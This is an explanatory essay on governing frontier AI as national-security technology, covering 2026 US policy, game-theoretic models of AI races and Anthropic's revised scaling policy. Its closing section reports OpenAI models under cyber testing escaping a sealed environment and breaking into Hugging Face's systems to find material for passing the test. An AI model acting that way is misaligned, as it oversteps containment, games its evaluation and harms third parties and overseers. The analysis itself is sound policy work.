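# Governing advanced AI as a national-security technology: why coordination fails and what preparation would require

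## Why advanced AI is treated as a matter of national security

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write and run software, answer expert questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. A few private companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. These companies sell to the general public and compete for customers, money and staff.

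Governments have recently begun to treat commercial AI systems somewhat like weapons designs, as technology that can shift power between countries and must be kept from rivals. This makes AI governance a coordination problem as well as an engineering one. Companies and states might all be safer if they developed AI more slowly, but each fears what it would lose by slowing down alone.

### What earns a technology this status

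States tend to treat a technology as a national-security matter when it shifts military or economic power, is dual-use (has both civilian and military uses), can cause nationwide harm, and is a target for theft by adversaries. Many technologies have only some of these properties. A jet engine's design, for example, matters in war and is worth stealing, but an engine failure causes only local damage.

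Ding and Dafoe (2020) propose a stricter test in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* for when an asset deserves attention from the top of the state. They multiply three factors: how important the asset is, how far its costs and benefits extend beyond the firms or military services that handle it, and how far those wider effects favour one nation over its rivals. An asset that scores zero on any factor therefore fails the test. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but it fails because most countries can build or buy one. The international fusion project ITER is important and hard to copy, but it fails because its gains will spread to every country. Integrated circuits meet all three criteria.

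Ding and Dafoe classed AI mainly with electricity and the railways, technologies that raise productivity almost everywhere but whose backers capture only part of the gain. They therefore expected private investors to put in too little. That expectation now looks wrong for frontier development, where a 2026 funding round valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion. Underinvestment is a more plausible worry today in safety and security work, where most of the benefit goes to people other than the investor. The test also mainly covers advantages that a country might miss or lose, and is less useful for thinking about accidents.

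"National-security-grade" is a description, not a legal category. Official attempts at such labels have a poor record. Ding and Dafoe recount that the United States set up a National Critical Technologies Panel in 1990 to decide which technologies were critical, but the panel gave no criteria, so the choice rested on the judgement of 13 people. Legal force comes from particular powers, such as procurement contracts or export controls. Export controls require permission before anyone sends goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign people.

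The closest thing the United States has to a legal threshold for AI is the "covered frontier model", a term from the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. As of October, the administration had still not published the framework built on that order (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

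### What happened in 2026

Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic opened only to approved security partners, is a concrete example of dual-use AI. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), about 50 organisations used it to search for flaws in software, and it flagged more than 10,000 serious ones that were previously unknown. Mozilla repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. These figures count flaws that defenders found, not attacks, but an attacker could run the same search and use any flaws they found first against banks, hospitals and power grids. State-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, according to company analyses that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite in the *International AI Safety Report*.

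The White House responded in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump placed AI "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in the country's history. He also told agencies to offer willing companies help against theft, including threat intelligence, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. The help also covers distillation, in which a rival copies part of a better model's ability by training its own model on that model's answers, without breaking in.

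A week after that memorandum, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the public model built on Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the technique was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the directive gave no details that would let anyone check the claim. Customers got the models back after weeks of negotiation, according to *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*,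 an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr that relayed a CNBC story.

As the episode also shows, advanced AI differs from most earlier technologies of this kind mainly in that private companies own frontier models and sell them on a mass market. The American military paid for ARPAnet, and the commercial internet grew out of it. The state buys AI from firms that already have other customers and can refuse its terms. Anthropic did so in early 2026, when it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", declared the company a "supply chain risk". Because the government did not build the models itself, the June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or alter a system on which American forces depend.

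Advanced AI is also harder to keep secret and control than a warhead because it is a mass-market product. Anthropic described the recalled model as one "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The state also does not automatically know what a company has built. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but the testing programme through which it sought that access was voluntary.

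### Who pays when something goes wrong

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. A frontier AI company might save money on guarding its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. If a thief then uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital bears the cost but had no share in the saving. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The externality is a good reason to agree with them, whatever one thinks of their specific measures.

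A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier cannot stop anyone from using. National defence is the textbook example. Published safety research is close to a public good because competitors can read it for free. Markets supply too little of these goods because each beneficiary can let others pay.

"Systemic risk" has more than one meaning. In everyday use it means the danger that a failure in one part of a system spreads to the rest, as when one bank's collapse brings down others. Bengio and colleagues use it for broad effects on society, specifically on the labour market and human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines it as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the chain of products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market,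 either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Unlike "national-security-grade", the European label brings legal duties for the model's developer.

### Two games with different remedies

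A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for all parties than one they could reach together, and that no party can avoid by acting alone. Game theory distinguishes two versions, illustrated here by two small tables. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to hold back so that safety work can keep up, or to race at full speed. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for distinguishing the games.

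In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best result of all:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 points by also holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing gives A more points in both cases, so A races. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 point when both could have had 3. Trust does not help, because A gains 2 points by racing if it is certain that B will hold back, compared with 1 point if B races.

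If a side that races is fined more than 2 points, holding back becomes its better choice whatever the other side does. The fine must be larger if some breaches go undetected. It must exceed 4 points if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and 20 if they catch one in ten. An agreement in this game therefore needs somebody who can detect breaches and somebody who can punish them, and the weaker one is, the stronger the other must be.

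A stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. It needs only one change to the table. The reward for racing alone falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because a developer that rushes ahead is likely to lose control of what it builds:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
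| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are stable outcomes, since neither side gains by switching alone. A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one half. The parties need assurance about each other rather than the threat of a fine, and that assurance might come from open inspection, advance notice of large training runs or a record of kept promises.

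Assurance is sometimes hard to get, though. If the payoff for being left behind is −5 instead of 0, A should hold back only if it is at least about 86 per cent sure that B will too. That is a lot of confidence for rival states to have in each other, and they may need inspectors to reach it even though neither wants to cheat.

Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, or the reverse, wastes effort or does harm. A hotline will not restrain two parties in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, insisting on a full system of sanctions may delay an agreement that both sides would have kept anyway. For comparison, in the standard model of a bank run, a depositor who expects the others to stay does best by staying. Deposit insurance therefore works by giving depositors assurance, without punishing those who withdraw. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper,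 instead counts bank runs among the failures in which the harmful choice is better for each person whatever others do, which seems wrong for the standard model.

Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes competition over AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects it because racing raises the risks for the racer and makes opponents more likely to race too. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman model a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They add that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs once survival is at stake. If they are right about commitments but the race is actually a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty could do little to stop it. The right model may also depend on the activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set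 of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

Whether the AI race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the players believe it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers who always choose the safe method collect 59 points each over the whole race, while two who always choose the unsafe method would collect 68 each if no disaster struck. The two outcomes are therefore equally good when the unsafe race carries a 13 per cent chance of losing everything. Below that level, both developers prefer the unsafe race, so they have no coordination failure to fix between them. The public may still suffer large harms that neither developer's score includes, and the remedy is then ordinary regulation of an externality. Two governments that disagree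 about the size of the danger may also disagree about whether they have a coordination problem.

### The main positions

The Trump administration has favoured letting companies lead AI development under light rules. Its June order rules out compulsory licences for new models, and the accord the president signed with six chief executives in September is voluntary, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

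Supporters of binding public regulation want legislatures to require incident reporting and independent evaluation of frontier models, and some American lawmakers would also require a "kill switch". Anthropic accepts part of this. It wants government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

Some people argue that the government should direct or own the leading AI project, much as it ran the atomic bomb programme. They doubt that companies can protect such a technology or should decide how it is used.

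Others want states to jointly cap or forbid the most dangerous AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, a view that fits the stag hunt far better than the prisoner's dilemma.

Some regard AI as a normal technology that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They would focus on resilience, such as faster repair of software flaws, so that society can withstand misuse without controlling who builds which systems.

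## Why competing companies move faster than they would jointly choose

### Liability runs out when the company's money does

The usual legal remedy for an externality is liability. If a court makes a company pay for the harm it causes, the company has a reason to prevent that harm. This works only up to the amount the company can pay. In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell described the "judgment-proof problem", in which people and firms that cannot pay a court's judgment in full have too little reason to be careful.

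Suppose a frontier company is worth $100 billion and its model could cause $1 trillion of harm. Bankruptcy limits the company's loss to $100 billion, so it faces at most a tenth of the cost. A safety measure that makes the disaster one percentage point less likely would prevent $10 billion of harm on average but save the company only $1 billion. If the measure costs $2 billion, a company that considers only its own finances will not buy it. It will also release some products that it would have abandoned if it had to cover their full expected harm.

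Richer companies can pay more in damages, and investors now value Anthropic at nearly the $1 trillion in this example. But much of such a valuation reflects guesses about future profits, which would shrink after a disaster, just as the claims arrived. Governments have sometimes capped liability below what a company could pay, as they did for nuclear operators.

Everyday failures are less of a problem. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files costs its maker sales, so the maker has reason to fix it with or without a lawsuit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to bring considerable safety investment for many types of accident, partly because reliability work is hard to separate from work on product quality. The neglect it describes concerns rare catastrophes. Its evidence includes a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests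 for dangerous capabilities. These stories suggest neglect but don't show how much safety work is missing.

A monopolist would also be judgment-proof, so liability alone cannot explain haste. For that, economists have turned to models of races.

### Close rivals and thin safety margins

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, meaning the speed at which it could build a transformative AI if it took no precautions. Each team also picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability to give its actual speed. The fastest team wins. The chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level, so if the winning team picked 0.7, the risk is 30 per cent.

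The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to another team. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses these elements to study promises to share the profits from winning the AI race, and notes that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first is not worth very much.

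Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

A simple case shows why. Let capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and let enmity be total. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford exactly as much safety as its lead over the second team. At any higher level, the second team could drop most of its own precautions and overtake it. With two teams the average lead is one third, and with five it is one sixth. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team settles on a safety level of one half when there are two teams and one fifth when there are five. The chance of disaster then works out as follows:

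| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding a precaution only reduces a team's chance of winning if the team doesn't know its position, but a team that can see a rival just behind it knows which precaution would make it lose the race.

In this model each team chooses only once, so it can neither respond when a rival speeds up nor slow down only for as long as the others do. Real companies can do both, which changes the model's result considerably.

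### When two companies can hold each other back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. The two economists, at MIT and Columbia, studied when profit-seeking companies would pace themselves, meaning slow down so that safety work can keep up, without a government forcing them to.

Each company picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1 and which neither company can change.

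No disaster can happen while the better of the two models stays at or below the threshold. Once that model exceeds it, both companies face the same hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause does not remove the hazard immediately, because the existing model stays dangerous until the threshold rises to its level.

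A company's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, each company's profit rises by α − β when both advance by one unit. The companies discount future profit at rate *r*.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any height above the threshold. In this example, α − β is 0.2, *g* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.3, with time in years, and both companies start level on the threshold with a profit of 1 a year.

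If the companies coordinate their pace, each advances at speed 0.4, so profits grow at a rate of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 a year without risk. That stream of profit is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.08), or about 4.55.

If both companies race, profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, but the hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as discounting does. The stream of profits is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ). At a hazard of 0.05 it is worth 6.67, so racing is better for both. At a hazard of 0.2 it is worth only 3.33.

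The two values are equal when λ is 0.12, which is (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing adds 12 percentage points to annual profit growth, so it is no longer worthwhile once the hazard subtracts more than 12 points. When the hazard varies with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use a single "effective hazard" in the same formula.

A hazard of 0.12 a year means an 11 per cent chance of disaster in the first year and about even odds within six years. Up to that level, two companies that cared only about profit would not want to pace, even if they could make a perfectly enforceable agreement to do so. They would tolerate this much risk because a disaster would cost them only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also counted some of society's losses would pace more readily.

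When the hazard is above 0.12, both companies would rather pace, but they may still race. Suppose a company has a small lead over a rival that races whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, it loses capability at rate 1 − *g*, and each lost unit lowers its payoff by α. Under an agreement, it would recover part of this loss because the rival would slow too, which is worth β to the leader, but it recovers nothing if it slows alone. Racing therefore remains a stable outcome, or equilibrium, until the hazard passes a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α.

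Assuming that α − β is 0.2 does not determine this second cutoff, so the table below uses two invented pairs of values, one for mild rivalry and one for fierce rivalry. The last row concerns secrecy.

| | Mild rivalry (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) | Fierce rivalry (α = 1.0, β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pacing beats joint racing above a hazard of | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Racing survives as an equilibrium up to a hazard of | 0.18 | 0.60 |
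| Longest concealment that pacing survives at a hazard of 0.15 | about 3 years | about 3 months |

Between the two cutoffs, the companies are in a stag hunt, so each does best by copying the other. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so it widens as each company's progress does more damage to the other's business. Two companies that compete for the same customers can therefore stay stuck in a race at hazard levels that would end a race between companies with separate markets. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but the all-out race is not.

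When the hazard is in the middle range, companies can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each keeps to the safe speed as long as the other does, and races forever once the other stops. The threat fails if a company can race in secret for long enough. Companies build and use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates risk. A company that secretly races during the delay gains a lead that its rival can never close. When rivalry is mild, that lead is worth so little that pacing survives a delay of almost three years, but when rivalry is fierce, a delay of a few months is enough to end it. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is high enough, and fails even with full openness if the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

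One remedy they suggest is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company and tracks its internal progress. Under their theory, companies have a selfish reason to want one, because a company that shows its own restraint can make restraint worthwhile for its rival.

Faster safety research also helps. If *g* were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the lower cutoff in the example would fall from 0.12 to 0.06. But companies will pause only if they don't start too far ahead of safety research. At a hazard of 0.2, two evenly matched companies already above the threshold would pause only if safety research needed less than about 16 months to catch up. If the wait were longer, they would lose too much growth and face too much danger during the pause, so both would give up on safety and race. Companies that would accept a pause today may therefore refuse one in two years.

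### How much faster, and why

Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster competing companies move than they would jointly choose in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper dated November 2026. The paper follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed share of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety, and the rest to serving customers.

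In the model, the racing companies put half of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would delay the finish to 69 months and cut that chance to 6 per cent. This rule would allow only 0.06 per cent of compute for capability research, which is close to a halt. Progress would continue because total compute doubles every six months, so a tiny share eventually becomes a large amount. A gentler rule that could delay the finish by no more than 12 months would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

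The companies move faster than they would under the common rule for two reasons. The first is that they compete for a commercial prize. A company that arrives a year before a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by 2.5. Someone wins the prize at any speed, so the companies gain nothing as a group when they all hurry. The second reason is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes, but each company counts only its own third of the loss that its speed makes more likely.

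Gan compares these forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25 per cent, just enough to offset the cost of waiting for the money. The hazard externality triples that to 0.75 per cent. The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points, so a racing company demands a reduction of about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the common rule's threshold.

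It's tempting to conclude that the contest causes nearly all of the danger, but the answer depends on which force one removes first:

| Forces at work | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule (63 of 69 percentage points). Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk from 75 to 33 per cent, which leaves 39 per cent of the gap (27 points) for the contest. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

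The order matters because the forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Removing either force also removes this multiplication. A policy that weakened one force while the other was still at full strength would therefore achieve a lot, and a policy that then weakened the second would seem to achieve much less.

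One company acting alone achieves little. If a single company drops to the 0.06 per cent share, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction if all three companies followed the same rule.

Audits without a speed limit don't slow the race either. When Gan raises the share of compute that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the racing companies put all their remaining compute into capability research, because better safety has made speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe still falls to 54 per cent, but adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, doesn't change the companies' reason to hurry.

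In the model, companies would slow to the jointly chosen pace on their own if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each company's research would also advance every other company's AI systems, so each would take into account all the hazard it adds. Gan lists what undermines this in practice: releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

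These numbers describe a scenario and were not estimated from the behaviour of real companies. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Only the 69 months is a result. Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half their compute to research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the share the other forces cannot explain, which is partly why its role is large.

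If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's average part falls from 65 to 44 per cent, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, no contest, however strong, makes the companies choose the assumed research share. The same happens if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because hurrying then shortens the dangerous period enough to partly offset the risk it adds. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask about a fast takeoff, where the risk should be higher, but someone who took them at face value could not use the calibration.

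The model also leaves out current sales. Its companies care only about where they stand at the end, so compute that serves customers earns them nothing. The 69-month figure should carry much less weight than the direction of the result.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In both of these models, greater danger eventually restrains the players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first version December 2025) describes a race in which greater danger does not restrain them. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Companies in a winner-takes-all market would face the same incentives.

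Suppose that AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, that deploying it costs 10, and that a disaster would cause each side a loss of 100. If AGI is safe, the side that deploys first gets its whole value, *V*, and the other side gets nothing. Going first is worth 0.8*V* − 20 − 10, where the 20 is the expected loss from a disaster. Going second is worth −20, because a disaster would strike both sides. The expected loss is the same either way, so each side prefers to go first whenever *V* exceeds 12.5.

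But going first has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds 37.5. When *V* is between 12.5 and 37.5, each side rushes to deploy a system from which it expects to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the cost of a disaster doubles to 200, the lower figure stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 62.5, so a worse disaster deters neither side and widens the region.

Confidence in one's own safety work strengthens the incentive to race. If one side thinks its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the figure of 12.5 falls to zero. That side will want to go first if AGI has any value to it, because going first prevents a launch it considers riskier. Tan sees this reasoning among the leaders of several AI companies, who have justified their speed by saying they are more careful than their rivals.

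One proposed remedy is for the first mover to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The uncertified launch would trigger the penalty, so enforcement would not depend on anyone being left to sue after a catastrophe. But for the first mover to choose what is best for both sides jointly, the bond would have to equal twice what the disaster would cost one side. Tan concedes that this would exceed any company's assets, so the judgment-proof problem remains, though a smaller bond would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive 40 per cent of it.

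The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that somebody always deploys, since Tan compares only going first with going second. If one side's patience meant that neither deployed yet, waiting would no longer carry the expected loss of 20, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan accepts something close to this, and limits the result to races already under way. The model shows how players act once they have stopped expecting restraint from each other, but it cannot show that they were right to stop expecting it.

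In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a related trap among companies. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety. As the number of companies grows, the industry shifts its resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

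Their result on resources complicates the case for slowing AI by restricting compute. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the danger only when the number of competitors exceeds the critical number. With fewer competitors, companies may spend some of the extra resources on safety, so restricting compute could make the outcome worse. Dziuda favours having fewer competitors and giving each more support.

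### Where the models disagree

In all of these models, rivalry makes the players faster or less careful than they would jointly choose to be. Their agreement is some evidence for this result, because the models differ in who is racing, what the players know and whether they can change their minds. The models agree less about how the number of rivals matters. Fudenberg and Koh and Tan study only two rivals. Gan finds that individual companies may slow down as the industry grows if each added company brings its own full share of danger, although total risk still rose in the cases calculated.

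The models also disagree about whether openness about capabilities helps. It raises the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model but makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's. Teams in the first model choose only once, so they can use a rival's position only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while companies in the second can respond later and punish a breach. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while AGI is far off, then set off a sprint when a lagging state sees its rival about to finish. Evaluators would probably do best to report whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace and say less about who is ahead.

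Models disagree about how rivals respond when one company slows down. University of Chicago reports that in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, rivals should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow a little if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and speed up if it is small. Neither claim has much evidence yet, and a company that slowed down expecting its rivals to do the same would be taking a considerable risk with its market position.

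None of the models accounts for the fact that nobody in the real race knows the hazard. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on exactly where the safety threshold lies, but real executives disagree about it. A company that puts the hazard at 0.05 a year has no reason to match the pace of one that puts it at 0.3. Independent evidence about danger might therefore encourage restraint as much as evidence about rivals does.

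Self-interest can sustain restraint, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. The companies must believe the danger is high, see each other's progress before a hidden lead becomes decisive, and start close enough to the safety threshold to tolerate the wait. The disaster must also ruin the companies themselves. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, its developer may stay solvent and its rivals may even profit. The companies would then count the hazard to themselves as close to zero, however large the harm. That puts them below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, where companies would keep racing even if they could see everything their rivals did.

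## Company promises of restraint and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

A company can promise to show restraint regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, and over the following weeks OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without a government order. This episode is the clearest evidence of how much restraint frontier companies will exercise on their own.

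### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Higher levels required stricter safeguards. Level 3, for example, covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it required Anthropic to guard their weights well enough that attackers without state backing were unlikely to steal them. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if its models improved faster than it could add the required safeguards. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

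In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would not accept a catastrophic risk from its own models just because other companies' models already posed one, since that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and rests on nearly the opposite argument. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous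 AI development*).

Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons when it announced the new version. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had helped less than Anthropic had hoped with safeguards that no company could manage alone. One example is protecting model weights against the best state hackers, which the RAND research institute describes as "currently not possible".

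The level 3 safeguards, which Anthropic switched on in May 2025, were manageable for the company. It gave up its promise before it reached levels at which the safeguards might be ruinous or impossible. Its two and a half years under the old policy are therefore weak evidence that any company would keep an unconditional promise when doing so would seriously harm it.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations:

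| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make a strong safety case | Match their overall level of protection, and delay until it does |
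| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | None |

The policy lists only the other three situations. The last one covers whatever they leave out, and it is where the models of AI races predict the thinnest safety margins. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the list does not cover, and that sentence remains in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic is therefore free to pause in the last situation, but the sentence gives nobody else a reason to expect that it will.

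Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors suits a stag hunt, in which holding back is worthwhile as long as the others do too. But the promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and the company concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

OpenAI had already reserved a similar freedom in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy because only a particular event triggers it. Under either policy, though, a company can relax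 its obligations because another company was careless.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with requirements to publish safety goals, publicly grade its own progress towards them, and issue a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. The company revised the policy four times between February and July. One revision strengthened oversight by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request an outside review. Another narrowed access to the completely unredacted Risk Report by requiring the company to share it with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff.

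People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether it broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from inside the company, points out that the policy had always allowed revision and had specifically warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers consider the commitments broken.

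The defence is right about the text, but it means that Anthropic can rewrite its promise whenever it likes. Such a promise gives little assurance to a rival that is deciding whether to slow down and needs to know what Anthropic will do next year.

### The breach

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. A sealed computing environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. They escaped it and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

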